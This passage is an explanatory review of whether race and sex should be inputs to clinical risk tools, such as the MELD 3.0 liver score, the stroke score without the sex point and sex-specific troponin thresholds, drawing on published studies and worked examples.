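Whether a race term steers care away from minority patients depends on the tool. A higher risk estimate can count against surgery, but in cancer screening it leads to a test, so leaving out a race term that raises minority patients' estimates can deny them care.

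### The argument from patient welfare

The most precise defence of race inputs is a proof by Manski and colleagues. A doctor has to choose between giving a drug and withholding it. The doctor knows the patient's age, test results and other details, and how often patients with those details have the illness. If the doctor also knows how that chance differs by race, the doctor can pick the better option for each racial group instead of one option for all of them. This can't reduce the total benefit, because

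average over groups of max(benefit of drug, benefit of no drug) ≥ max(average benefit of drug, average benefit of no drug)

The two sides are equal if the same option is best for every group. Otherwise the left side is larger, by an amount that Manski and colleagues also derive:

gain from using race = share of patients whose best treatment changes × average gain to those patients

Nothing in the proof is particular to race. Any input that changes the estimated chance of illness can only help, on the same reasoning.

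The proof assumes that the doctor knows the true chance of illness in every group, that the recorded outcome is the illness itself, that treating one patient takes nothing from another, and that total benefit is the goal. The last assumption is a value judgment. Manski and colleagues show that a patient who strongly dislikes disparities might prefer everyone getting the worse treatment to being the only one who gets the better one. They ask critics to explain why the benefit of omitting race outweighs the harm to patients' care. That is a fair request, but it presumes that omitting race harms care, which depends on the other three, factual assumptions.

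### When race helps and when it harms

Suppose a clinic has 3,000 patients in group A and 1,000 in group B, and gives a preventive drug to anyone whose estimated risk is above 7%. Race is the only input to its model that distinguishes the two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Case 1: accurate records** | | |
| True risk | 4% | 10% |
| Recorded risk | 4% | 10% |
| Model without race | 5.5%, no drug | 5.5%, no drug |
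| Model with race | 4%, no drug | 10%, drug |
| **Case 2: half of group B's events unrecorded** | | |
| True risk | 8% | 12% |
| Recorded risk | 8% | 6% |
| Model without race | 7.5%, drug | 7.5%, drug |
| Model with race | 8%, drug | 6%, no drug |

In Case 1, 120 people in group A and 100 in group B will have the event. The race-free model predicts a 5.5% risk (220/4,000) for everyone, so nobody reaches the 7% treatment threshold. Adding race raises group B's predicted risk to 10%, so all 1,000 of its members qualify for treatment. At a 7% threshold, each needless treatment counts as 7/93 of a useful one, so treating group B has a net benefit of 100 − 900 × 7/93, or about 32 useful treatments.

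In Case 2, 240 people in group A and 120 in group B will have the event, but the records show only 60 of those in group B, perhaps because some of its patients never see a doctor who could make the diagnosis. The race-free model estimates everyone's risk at 300 ÷ 4,000 = 7.5%, so everyone gets the drug, which is the right decision. With race as an input, the model estimates group B's risk at 6%, so the sicker group doesn't get the drug, a loss of about 54 useful treatments.

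The race-free model gets Case 2 right by luck. It still puts group B's risk far too low, but group A's better records pull the estimate above the 7% treatment threshold. With these true risks, a model that includes race puts group B below the threshold when the records miss more than about 42% of the group's events. If they miss more than about 67%, the race-free estimate also falls below the threshold, and that model recommends treatment for neither group.

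If evaluators audited the models against the clinic's own records, adding race would look better in both cases. In Case 2, the model with race would appear perfectly calibrated, and the race-free model would appear to overestimate group B's risk. To discover the mistake, evaluators need a second measure of illness, such as a blood test given to a random sample of both groups.

A label can also record a decision instead of an illness. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* compares models that use race with models that don't in predicting which emergency patients a hospital will admit. It warns that including race may lead to underestimates for some groups, and suggests using race to audit such models instead of as an input. This is sound advice when the label is admission, because if doctors admit one group less readily than equally ill patients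 from another, a model that includes race learns to predict lower admission rates for the first group.

### Experiments with and without race

Khor and colleagues tested how including race changes predictions of whether bowel cancer will return after surgery, in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (2023). They used the records of 4,230 patients of Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a health insurer with its own hospitals, who had surgery between 2008 and 2013. One model left race out, and a second included it and let its effect vary with the stage of the cancer. The researchers assumed that doctors would more closely follow patients whose predicted three-year risk of recurrence was above 5%. They chose this low threshold because missing a recurrence is much worse than doing an unnecessary test.

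The race-free model was well calibrated overall, but for Black patients it overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones. Including race largely corrected this. The table gives the other main results, with net benefit as a percentage of the highest value possible in each group.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,249 | 554 | 937 | 490 |
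| Recurrence within three years | 9.5% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| Recurrences missed, without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Recurrences missed, with race | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False positive rate, without race | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| False positive rate, with race | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |
| Net benefit, without race | 62.7% | 72.5% | 65.2% | 65.7% |
| Net benefit, with race | 60.4% | 70.9% | 66.2% | 67.5% |
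| Net benefit of following everyone closely | 50.5% | 70.5% | 67.5% | 62.3% |

Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer on most measures, but the result is less impressive when the percentages are converted to numbers of patients. Multiplying the rates by the expected recurrences in each group suggests that the model with race caught about ten more recurrences among minority patients and missed about ten more among white patients, so the total number missed hardly changed.

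Net benefit fell for white and Black patients and rose for the other two groups. It fell for Black patients because the model caught perhaps one more recurrence among them but flagged many more patients who stayed well. For Hispanic patients, following everyone closely did better than using any of the models. The study is good evidence that race improved calibration but weak evidence that it improved care, because the differences in net benefit are one or two points and were published without confidence intervals.

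The team also tried giving every input a different weight for each racial group, and training a separate model for each group. Both approaches had a lower AUROC than the race-free model in every group, probably because the smaller groups had too few recurrences to learn from.

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) argue in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* that including race in a model can also compensate for poor records. They studied 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 in the American Southeast, 69% of them Black, most of whom had joined the study at community health centres. Doctors use a family history of bowel cancer to decide who needs early screening. Among white participants, those who reported a family history had 1.74 times the odds of developing the cancer within ten years (95% interval 1.25 to 2.38). Among Black participants, the odds ratio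 was 0.98 (0.72 to 1.29), so reported family history had no detectable association with later cancer.

Black participants had higher cancer rates than white participants but were less likely to report a family history (5.9% vs. 8.4%) and more likely to answer "don't know" (7.2% vs. 4.4%). Zink and colleagues infer that many Black participants had affected relatives they did not know about. A model without race gives "no family history" the same weight for everyone and so underestimates Black participants' risk.

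The researchers then built a model that included race and let the weight of family history differ between Black and white participants. AUROC barely changed, rising from 0.608 to 0.611 for Black participants and from 0.612 to 0.613 for white participants. But calibration improved for both groups, and the share of Black people among the half of participants with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. If a clinic offered screening to the half with the highest predicted risk, leaving out race would mean fewer Black patients were offered it.

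Unrecorded family history probably explains only a small part of the difference. Among participants who reported no family history, the odds of cancer were 1.38 times as high for Black people as for white people. If 5% of those Black participants had affected relatives they didn't know about, and a family history raised the odds by 80%, the group's average odds would rise by only about 4%. Zink and colleagues point to unequal screening, access to care and environment as other likely causes. The result held when they added education, income and insurance to the model. It also held under other definitions of the cancer outcome, which makes a biased label less likely. They caution that race adjustment may not help where the label is biased.

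Suriyakumar and colleagues show how adding race or sex to a model can make predictions worse for some groups of patients. They propose two conditions for what they call fair use. Each group should get predictions at least as accurate as those of a model without the group information, and no group should get better predictions by reporting a different identity. A developer can check both conditions by training one extra model.

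Adding age and sex to a model can reduce its total mistakes while making it worse for one group, as a made-up data set of 101 people illustrates. All 24 young women and all 27 old men are healthy, while all 25 young men and all 25 old women have the disease. A model without age or sex predicts that everyone is healthy and makes 50 mistakes. A simple model with one weight for age and one for sex can't represent this pattern. The best it can do is predict disease for everyone except the old men, which cuts the mistakes to 24. But all 24 mistakes are on young women, for whom the first model was always right.

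In four of six clinical data sets, they found that a standard regression with group information failed the fair-use test on error rates for at least one group. The groups in those data were mostly combinations of age and sex. To study race, they used a separate set of 2,066 intensive care patients on continuous dialysis, about half of whom died in intensive care. Adding sex and race lowered the overall error in predicting death by 1.4 percentage points, to 27.1%, but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and by 1.9 points for men recorded as neither Black nor white. The latter group would have received more accurate predictions if their records had listed any other race.

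The exact figures are unreliable because the test set had only about 400 patients, divided among six groups. The mechanism is real, however, and it doesn't contradict the proof by Manski and colleagues. The proof assumes a doctor who knows the true chance of illness for every combination of characteristics, whereas a fitted model has to estimate it, often with one weight per characteristic and few patients in each group.

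### How many decisions change

Better predictions help patients only if they change their treatment. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) measured how many people would be affected in this way among about 18,000 adults in a national American health survey. They predicted diabetes from age and body mass index, with and without race, and assumed that people should be screened if their risk was above 1.5%.

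The model without race was badly calibrated. Asian adults with an estimated risk of 1% had a true risk of about 2%, and white adults with an estimated risk of 2% had a true risk just under 1.5%. Adding family history, income, insurance and several other inputs did not fix this. But 84% of Asian, 93% of white, 96% of Hispanic and 97% of Black adults got the same recommendation with or without race in the model. If a screening test costs $100, counting the patient's time, including race was worth about $1.50 per person on average. It was worth nearly $8 for Asian adults and about five cents or less for Black and Hispanic adults.

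Including race brings only a small gain because doctors set the testing threshold at the risk where the test's benefits and burdens balance. A patient just on the wrong side of it therefore loses very little. In the formula of Manski and colleagues, the share of patients whose testing decision changes and their average gain are both small.

In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (2025), Coots, Saghafian and colleagues repeated the analysis for statins, drugs to prevent breast cancer, and lung cancer scans. One unit of net benefit is the value of correctly treating or screening one person who has or will get the disease.

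| Decision | Patients with the same decision either way | Net benefit per 10,000 without race | Extra net benefit with race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statins | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Drugs to prevent breast cancer | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer scans | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

No racial group gained more than 17 per 10,000 for any of the three diseases. But across 50 million adults, even a gain of 2 per 10,000 would be worth as much as correctly treating 10,000 people.

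Coots and colleagues assumed that existing models with race were accurate and produced race-free versions by averaging over the racial groups, so their method can estimate the value of accuracy but can't show whether the race term itself is wrong. They acknowledge that if a difference in recorded disease comes from biased diagnosis, including race could make the errors worse.

If the label is sound, the case for including race is much stronger when allocating a scarce treatment than when helping a patient decide about a test that anyone can have. Suppose only the quarter of adults with the highest heart risk, those above 12%, could get statins. Many patients just below that cut-off would benefit substantially from the drug, so wrongly excluding them would be harmful. In this scenario, including race would bring Black patients about 80 extra units of benefit per 10,000, on top of 533 without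 it.

Scarcity also weakens one of the arguments for reform. DiMe's *Removing harmful race-based clinical algorithms*, a toolkit for hospitals, tells doctors that correcting bias does not reduce the quality of care for other patients. That may be true of blood pressure pills, but it isn't true of donor kidneys, because moving one patient up the waiting list makes another wait longer. The toolkit is less absolute about removing race than its title suggests. It opposes removing race from every algorithm as a blanket rule, and it accepts replacements that use race fairly.

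### What the public prefers

Some critics argue that many patients find the use of race offensive. Manski replies that these patients may still accept it if the health benefit is large enough. Surveys suggest that most people accept it. Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that in a nationally representative survey of 1,750 American adults by Diao and colleagues, 79.8% wanted their doctor to use all available information, including race, and 20.1% wanted race left out. The wording may have raised the 79.8% figure, since few people would ask a doctor to ignore information.

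A 2026 survey of 994 adults in 43 countries, with roughly equal numbers from ten racial and ethnic groups, covered attitudes toward specific inputs. It found that 75.3% of respondents were comfortable with race or ethnicity in a medical calculator, compared with 47.1% for a postal code. If the doctor explained why race was used, 87.9% were comfortable with it. Only 12.8% agreed that race should never play a part in clinical decisions.

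This complicates plans to replace race with a measure of neighbourhood deprivation, since patients may trust the replacement less. But patients who are willing to share their race have not necessarily given informed consent to a particular formula. Someone comfortable with race in a calculator might object on learning that it would delay their own referral. The finding about explanations is the most useful in practice, because a hospital that keeps a race input can tell patients what the input does.

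### Questions that decide a case

In 2020, the US Congress asked the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to review the use of race and ethnicity in health care algorithms. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* reports that the agency also invited public comments to inform the review. According to Adibi and Sadatsafavi, reviews on this subject have found that algorithms can worsen or reduce disparities whether or not they include race, and that either adding or removing race can be a remedy.

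Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues (2024) take a similar position in *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*, which gives developers 31 items on developing and using prediction models when race may predict the outcome. They distinguish bias, which concerns a model's accuracy for each group, from fairness, which concerns whether decisions based on the model are just. The group included Goel and Kent, who co-wrote both studies by Coots and colleagues, and Ustun, who co-wrote the fair-use study, so the guidance isn't an independent check on those studies' findings.

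The first question about any tool is what its score is for. A norm that defines healthy function risks treating the effects of deprivation as normal, while a prediction of future illness usually does not. An article in Inverse by a researcher who simulated both kinds of algorithm also separates diagnostic tools from those that predict a later event. A doctor unsure of a diagnostic score can often order a test to check it. If the score is used to ration something scarce, small errors near the cut-off matter much more, and evaluators should look more closely at the effects of both including and omitting race.

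Next, the developers should check whether the outcome label is accurate. Deaths are hard to miss, but a diagnosis depends on who sees a doctor, and a hospital admission depends on the doctor's judgement. If the developers suspect that one group's events go unrecorded, they can calculate what share would have to be missing to reverse the decision, as in Case 2. If 5% would be enough, they shouldn't add race until they have better outcome data. If it would take 60% and the outcome comes from a cancer registry, missing events are much less likely to change the decision.

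Developers then have to work out who benefits from a higher score, which depends on whether it makes treatment more or less likely. They should count the patients in each group who cross the threshold and estimate what happens to them, since a change in calibration alone doesn't show whether anyone is better off. The fair-use test also requires, as a minimum, that a race input not make predictions less accurate for any group that has to supply it.

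Finally, another input might work better than race. Khor and colleagues note that researchers have sometimes replaced race with other factors without losing accuracy in any group, as in some kidney formulas and a calculator for children's urinary infections. To test a possible replacement, developers can add it to the model without race, then check whether adding race still improves predictions for new patients. There may be no good replacement. In the diabetes study, income, insurance and family history did not correct the model. If developers keep race for that reason, they should say what they think it represents and set a date to test it again. If they remove race from the model, the hospital still needs to record it, because evaluators can't otherwise check whether the new formula works as well for Black patients as for white patients.

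## Deciding whether sex should be an input

Most formulas that no longer include race still include sex. The newer kidney formulas do, and the PREVENT heart equations have separate versions for women and men. The usual reason is that some sex differences have a known biological cause. Muscle produces creatinine, and men on average have more muscle than women, so a man will usually have a higher creatinine level than a woman whose kidneys filter equally well. Developers once made a similar claim about Black and white patients, but later analyses called it into question.

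Troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, is another example. Laboratories set the upper limit of normal at the 99th centile, the level that 99% of healthy people fall below. *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* (Lee, Ferry and colleagues, 2019) notes that this limit is about twice as high in men as in women. Because the limit is based on healthy people, the difference is unlikely to come from doctors failing to diagnose or treat women.

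The reasoning is weaker when a formula uses sex to predict an illness, because the recorded outcome may depend on how doctors treat women. In the Scottish trial that Lee and colleagues analysed, a panel of doctors used the records to decide which patients with heart damage had had a heart attack. But only 22% of the women had an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, compared with 43% of the men. The researchers accept that the panel may therefore have missed heart attacks in women.

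If a model that includes sex is trained on records that miss women's heart attacks, it would underestimate women's risk and still look well calibrated on those records. The same can happen in a model that includes race when one group's events go unrecorded. A sex term that corrects a blood test avoids this problem but can have others, as in the liver transplant score.

### Adding sex to the liver transplant score

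American hospitals add about 13,000 people a year to the waiting list for a liver, and fewer than 9,000 receive one, according to Bai (2022), in *New scoring system to fix sex disparity in liver transplants*. A patient's place on the list depends largely on the MELD score (model for end-stage liver disease), which estimates the risk of dying soon. The original score uses three blood tests: creatinine, bilirubin (a waste product that the liver normally clears) and INR (a measure of how slowly the blood clots). A 2016 version, MELD-Na, added sodium. *Comparison of Postoperative MELD-Based Scores in Predicting Mortality After Liver Transplantation* gives the formulas, where ln is the natural logarithm:

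MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.20 × ln(INR) + 6.43

MELD-Na = MELD + 1.32 × (137 − sodium) − 0.033 × MELD × (137 − sodium)

Neither version of the MELD score includes sex, so a woman gets fewer points than a man with equally poor kidney function. *Systematic Sex-Based Inequity in the MELD Score-Based Allocation System for Liver Transplantation* reports that, in German data, women who received a transplant without being on dialysis had lower creatinine than men (0.94 against 1.04 mg/dL) but worse estimated kidney function (eGFR 52 against 69). This comparison is partly circular because eGFR formulas usually include sex.

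The effect on the waiting list is better established. *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents* cites large studies in which women had 30% higher odds of death than men. Women's transplant rate was 9% below men's before hospitals adopted MELD and 14% below afterwards.

Kim, Mannalithara and colleagues (2021), in *MELD 3.0*, re-estimated the score with recent data and additional variables. The United States adopted their version in July 2023. It adds 1.33 points for female sex and takes account of albumin, a protein that the liver makes:

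MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 × ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 × (137 − sodium) − 0.24 × (137 − sodium) × ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 × ln(INR) + 11.14 × ln(creatinine) + 1.85 × (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 × (3.5 − albumin) × ln(creatinine) + 6

All the versions count creatinine, bilirubin and INR values below 1 as 1 and limit sodium to between 125 and 137. MELD 3.0 caps creatinine at 3.0 instead of 4.0.

A woman with a creatinine of 1.2, bilirubin of 4, INR of 1.8, sodium of 132 and albumin of 2.8 has an original MELD of 1.74 + 5.24 + 6.58 + 6.43, or about 20.0. The sodium terms raise it to 20.0 + 6.6 − 3.3 = 23.3. Her MELD 3.0 is 1.33 + 6.32 + 4.10 − 1.66 + 5.34 + 2.03 + 1.30 − 0.23 + 6, or about 24.5. The German study's correction multiplied women's average creatinine by about 1.27, so a man with the same kidney function as her would have a creatinine of roughly 1.5.

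| | Woman, creatinine 1.2 | Man with similar kidneys, creatinine 1.5 | Points the woman loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MELD | 20.0 | 22.1 | 2.1 |
| MELD-Na | 23.3 | 25.1 | 1.8 |
| MELD 3.0 | 24.5 | 25.4 | 0.9 |

The waiting list uses whole numbers, so under MELD-Na the woman has 23 points and the man 25, while under MELD 3.0 both have 25. A second German study, *Revising the MELD Score to Address Sex-Bias in Liver Transplant Prioritization*, made the same kind of calculation for 650 women. They lost a median of 2.2 points and up to 5.4 because of creatinine under the older scores, but a median of 0.3 under MELD 3.0. Under the older scoring, 72 of the women scored below 20 but would have reached 20 if they had been men.

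A fixed bonus corrects some women's scores too little and others' too much. The woman in the example is still 0.9 points behind. But the score treats a woman's creatinine of 0.75 and a man's of 0.95 both as 1, so her lower creatinine doesn't reduce her score relative to his, and she still gets the 1.33 points. Kidney function doesn't justify the bonus in her case, though the bonus may still be right if women face other risks that the blood tests don't capture.

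### Whether the new liver score helped women

MELD 3.0 ranks patients only slightly better than MELD-Na, with a concordance index of 0.869 versus 0.862, according to *From MASLD to MELD 3.0*. In the simulation that led to its adoption, waiting-list deaths fell from 7,850 to 7,788, and 14.9% of women moved into a higher score category.

Two studies of the change to MELD 3.0 reach opposite conclusions. Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*, compared American patients listed before and after the change and concluded that it had failed to close the survival gap between women and men. But in their figures, the gap in 180-day survival on the list narrowed from 0.95 percentage points (92.94% for women and 93.89% for men) to 0.51 (92.26% and 92.77%).

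Each of these gaps is uncertain by about one point either way, so the gap may have closed, narrowed or stayed the same. The study has other weaknesses. Di Napoli and colleagues describe the two groups as covering 443 days of listings each, but the dates they give cover 324 and 417 days. They also stopped following patients who left the list, so their count leaves out any woman who died after a hospital removed her for being too ill for surgery.

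The magazine Hep reports that a study presented at a conference of American liver specialists found that, since the change to MELD 3.0, women have been more likely to join the list and receive a transplant, and less likely to drop off the list. These outcomes are closer to what the score can influence directly. The evidence so far suggests that MELD 3.0 improved women's access to transplants, but it is still unclear whether fewer women die waiting.

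Creatinine is also only part of the problem. Women are smaller on average, so the typical donor's liver may not fit them. Di Napoli and colleagues cite research showing that women shorter than 166 cm die more often while waiting, and that one or two extra points for the shortest 8% of women would reduce deaths. Kim and colleagues considered height but chose sex because they thought its effect was larger and more consistent. The national allocation system also grants exception points for conditions such as liver cancer, and women receive fewer of them because that cancer is more common in men.

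Some researchers have predicted deaths more accurately by replacing creatinine with eGFR. *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities* compares MELD 3.0 with GEMA-Na, which takes this approach. However, eGFR formulas also use sex, so this approach moves the sex term to another part of the calculation without removing it.

### Removing sex from the stroke score

In atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, blood can pool in the heart and form clots that cause a stroke. Anticoagulants prevent many of these strokes but can cause dangerous bleeding, so doctors use a score, CHA₂DS₂-VASc, to decide who should take them. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, disease of the arteries, age 65 to 74 and female sex, and two points each for age 75 or over and a previous stroke. The 2024 European guideline recommended CHA₂DS₂-VA, the same score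 without the point for sex.

One reason for the change was that the point appeared to be out of date. Strokes have become less common among people with atrial fibrillation, and the extra risk associated with being female has shrunk. Another reason, according to *Sex differences in stroke risk assessment and severity*, was to make the score clearer and avoid overtreating women because of their sex.

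Removing the sex point and the higher threshold for women changes treatment only where doctors or software had been applying one threshold to both sexes. MDCalc gives the score at which doctors should consider anticoagulants as 1 for men and 2 for women. A 70-year-old woman with no other risk factors scored 2 and a similar man scored 1, so both reached their thresholds. Without the sex point, both score 1, and the threshold is 1 for everyone. The extra point and the higher threshold cancelled each other out for every woman, whatever her other risks.

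*Stroke risk of females versus males in asian patients with atrial fibrillation* (2025) points out that the recommendation had level C evidence, the lowest of the three grades in European guidelines. Later research broadly supports the recommendation. *Is Sex Still an Important Variable in Stroke Risk with Atrial Fibrillation?* (Crawford, 2025) reviews a comparison of the two scores in GLORIA-AF, a large international registry of patients with recent atrial fibrillation, and concludes that including sex probably matters less than it did decades ago. MDCalc also describes the two scores as performing similarly, pending more validation.

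These comparisons are a weaker test of the sex point than they appear. The point adds the same amount to every woman's score and nothing to any man's, so it can't change the ranking within either sex, and the AUROC within each sex is the same for both scores. The scores can differ only in how they rank a woman against a man. Many patients in modern registries also take anticoagulants, which prevent some of the strokes that the scores are meant to predict. A better test would check whether untreated women and men with the same CHA₂DS₂-VA score have the same stroke rate, but such patients are hard to find now that most people at high risk are offered treatment.

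### Separate troponin thresholds for women and men

Lee and colleagues analysed High-STEACS, a trial of 48,282 patients with a suspected heart attack at ten Scottish hospitals. Each hospital began with an older troponin test and one threshold for both sexes, either 40 or 50 ng/L. The hospitals then switched, at randomly allocated times, to a more sensitive test with thresholds of 16 ng/L for women and 34 ng/L for men.

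After hospitals adopted a new test with separate thresholds for women and men, the share of women found to have heart damage rose from 16% to 22%, while the share of men rose from 20% to 21%. The separate thresholds account for only part of this increase because the test changed at the same time. Of the 1,470 additional women, 901 (61%) were found because of the lower threshold for women. Their levels were between 16 ng/L, the threshold for women, and 26 ng/L, the new test's threshold when women and men share one.

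Within a year, 13.4% of those 901 women had another heart attack or died of heart disease, almost the same as the 13.0% among the 569 women with higher levels. The figure was about 2% among women below the threshold.

Diagnosing more women did not measurably improve their outcomes in the first year. Among women with heart damage, 18% had a heart attack or died of heart disease before the switch and 17% after it (adjusted hazard ratio 1.11, 95% interval 0.92 to 1.33). Among men, the share fell from 18% to 15% (0.85, 0.71 to 1.01).

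Undertreatment is one likely reason. After the switch, 15% of women and 34% of men with heart damage had a procedure to open or bypass a blocked artery, and 16% of women and 26% of men started a statin. Some of this difference was justified, because more of the women had heart damage from causes other than a heart attack, for which no trial has established a treatment. But among patients whose heart attack came from a diseased artery, 35% of women and 57% of men had the procedure. Lee and colleagues also found that the procedures and anti-clotting drugs seemed to work less well in women, but this comparison may be misleading because doctors chose who received them.

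A longer follow-up, *Implementation of a high sensitivity cardiac troponin I assay*, found fewer heart attacks and deaths over five years among the patients only the new test had identified, most of whom were women. The analysis was observational and can't separate the effect of the thresholds from that of the better test. *Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin* reports that in a Swedish study of 12,489 patients, separate thresholds increased heart attack diagnoses by 11.5% in women and 9.8% in men, without a clear effect on outcomes (hazard ratio 0.91, 0.80 to 1.03).

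In *Clinical implications of sex-specific upper reference limits for high-sensitivity cardiac troponin I*, Bima (2025) argues for a single threshold for men and women. Two cardiologists reviewed 7,137 patients twice, once with a threshold of 26.2 ng/L for everyone and once with separate thresholds for each sex.

| First troponin test | Sensitivity, women | Sensitivity, men | False positive rate, women | False positive rate, men |
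|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 77% | 79% | 7% | 6% |
| Separate thresholds | 85% | 74% | 9% | 5% |

By these figures the single threshold is fairer, and the choice changed only 27 patients' final diagnoses, with 12 women gaining a heart attack diagnosis and 15 men losing one. But the definition of a heart attack includes a troponin level above the threshold, so each threshold helped determine the diagnoses it was tested against, and equal sensitivity can't show which threshold is right.

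Later events are better evidence because they don't depend on the threshold. *Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin* describes a study of 19,501 people in which the same troponin T level signaled a greater relative increase in risk for women than for men. Women with a level of 10 ng/L had 9.7 times the risk of a heart attack, stroke or death from heart disease that women with an undetectable level had. For men, the ratio was 5.6.

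In August 2026, four cardiology organisations published a new international definition of a heart attack, which uses sex-specific 99th centiles to define heart damage (summarised by Nedungadi (2026) in *Top Things to Know*). According to HCPLive (2026), the task force chose these because a single threshold systematically misses heart damage in women. The evidence supports this claim about diagnosis. CODE-MI, a trial described in *High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin*, tests whether a lower threshold for women also improves their treatment and outcomes.

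### Training models with and without sex

Few researchers have trained the same model with and without sex and published the results for each sex. In the Minnesota mortality data, Wang and colleagues found that removing sex left the concordance index almost unchanged among men (0.598 with sex, 0.601 without) and among women (0.668 with, 0.669 without). As in the stroke score, the sex term in a standard regression adds a constant to every woman's score, so removing it can change how patients rank within each sex only by slightly changing the other weights. All the large changes Wang and colleagues found were in comparisons between women and men.

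The sex term matters more for calibration, which the experiment did not measure. In the Dutch readmission data that Markus used, 12.2% of men and 9.8% of women returned to hospital within 30 days. If nothing else in the records reflected sex, a model without it would predict about 11% on average for both, which is 1.2 points too low for men and 1.2 too high for women. In practice, diagnoses and medicines carry some information about sex, so the error would probably be smaller. It would matter only for patients whose predicted risk is close to a decision threshold.

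Training a separate model for each sex lets each input's weight differ between women and men, but Markus found little benefit. For readmission, AUROC changed by at most 0.004 in either sex. For dementia, AUROC fell by 0.009 in men and 0.001 in women with a standard regression, and by 0.022 in men and 0.005 in women with a more flexible method. The Brier score, which Markus used to measure calibration, changed by no more than 0.001.

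That last result is weak evidence that calibration stayed the same. Only 2.3% of the people in the dementia data developed the disease, so predicting 2.3% for everyone would give a Brier score of about 0.022. The real models scored 0.021. When an outcome is this rare, a model can be badly calibrated for one sex with almost no effect on the Brier score. A calibration plot for each sex would be more informative.

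These results support starting with one model that includes sex. Developers should let the weight of a particular input differ by sex only if there is a reason to expect a difference, as there is for diabetes in predicting heart disease. They should train separate models only when both sexes have enough cases.

### Transgender and intersex patients

A tool that uses sex as an input usually accepts only "male" or "female". The choice can be difficult for a transgender patient, whose gender differs from the sex recorded at birth, or an intersex patient, whose chromosomes, hormones or anatomy don't fit the usual pattern of either sex. The effect of this choice on the result varies widely between tools.

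| Tool | Effect of entering "female" instead of "male" |
|---|---|
| MELD 3.0 | Adds 1.33 points |
| CHA₂DS₂-VASc | Adds 1 point, but the treatment threshold is also 1 point higher |
| CHA₂DS₂-VA | None |
| Troponin I in High-STEACS | Lowers the threshold from 34 to 16 ng/L |
| Older kidney formula | Lowers eGFR by 26% |

The woman in the liver example would have a MELD 3.0 score of 23 instead of 25 if a clerk recorded her as male. A troponin result of 25 ng/L would count as heart damage in a patient recorded as female and as normal in one recorded as male.

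The right entry depends on what sex stands for in the formula. Where it stands for muscle, as in formulas that use creatinine, hormone treatment can change which entry is right. Testosterone builds muscle and tends to raise creatinine, so the male value may suit a transgender man who has taken it for years better than one who never has. Oestrogen treatment usually reduces muscle, so the best value for a transgender woman may lie between the male and female ones. For troponin, heart size probably matters as well, and hormones taken in adulthood are less likely to change that completely. The sex on an intersex patient's birth certificate may be a poor guide to either muscle or heart size.

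A doctor can start by calculating the result once with each sex entered. If both results are on the same side of the treatment threshold, the choice of entry doesn't affect treatment. If they aren't, a more direct measurement is better than a guess. For the kidneys, this could be a directly measured filtration rate. For a suspected heart attack, a second troponin test a few hours later shows whether the level is rising or falling, and either change is a sign of new damage regardless of sex.

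Deciding which sex to enter is harder with MELD 3.0, because a transplant team can't substitute another kidney measurement for creatinine. The team has to choose, and the extra 1.33 points for female sex may put the patient ahead of someone else. A written policy that the team applies before it knows the effect on a patient's rank would be fairer than deciding case by case.

### How far the case for sex differs from the case for race

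The case for including sex is stronger than the case for including race when sex is used to correct a measurement. Researchers can measure the sex difference in creatinine or troponin in healthy people, and it has a biological explanation. Developers can also estimate a sex term much more precisely than a term for a small racial group.

The argument weakens when a sex term predicts illness. The extra stroke risk in women shrank within a few decades, as an association with race might, and a change in women's chromosomes was not the reason. Records of heart attacks depend on which patients doctors investigate, whatever group those patients belong to. A norm for one sex can also hide disease, as a race-specific lung norm can. If many of the apparently healthy men used to set the troponin threshold had undetected heart disease, the male threshold would be too high. In High-STEACS, men and women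 below their own thresholds had similar rates of later heart attacks and deaths (3% and 2%), which is some reassurance that the male threshold is not too high.

People may see the two inputs differently partly because of who benefits. The race coefficient in the kidney formula delayed Black patients' access to transplants, while the sex term in MELD 3.0 moves women up the liver transplant list. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* notes that adding points for female sex seems to conflict with MELD's original aim of measuring only how ill a patient is. The objection is weaker if the points correct for a blood test that understates how ill women are, and stronger if they compensate for a shortage of small donor livers, which is unrelated to how ill a patient is. Points based on height would compensate for that shortage better, because they would also help short men and would not go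 to tall women who don't need them.

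## Replacing the race coefficient in kidney function

To test the race term in a kidney formula, researchers inject a substance that the kidneys remove from the blood, such as iothalamate, and measure how quickly it disappears. They compare this direct measurement of filtration with each formula's estimate, separately for Black patients and everyone else. Replacing the race coefficient was harder than deleting it because, in these comparisons, American researchers have not found a formula that uses creatinine alone, leaves out race and is equally accurate for both groups.

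### Estimating filtration from creatinine

Muscles release creatinine into the blood at a fairly steady rate, and the kidneys filter it out. If filtration halves, creatinine builds up to about twice its old level, at which point the kidneys again remove as much each day as the muscles release. A doctor can therefore estimate filtration from a single blood sample. The estimate goes wrong in people who make an unusual amount of creatinine, so a bodybuilder's healthy kidneys can look weak and a frail patient's failing kidneys can look normal. Formulas include age as well as sex because younger people have more muscle on average.

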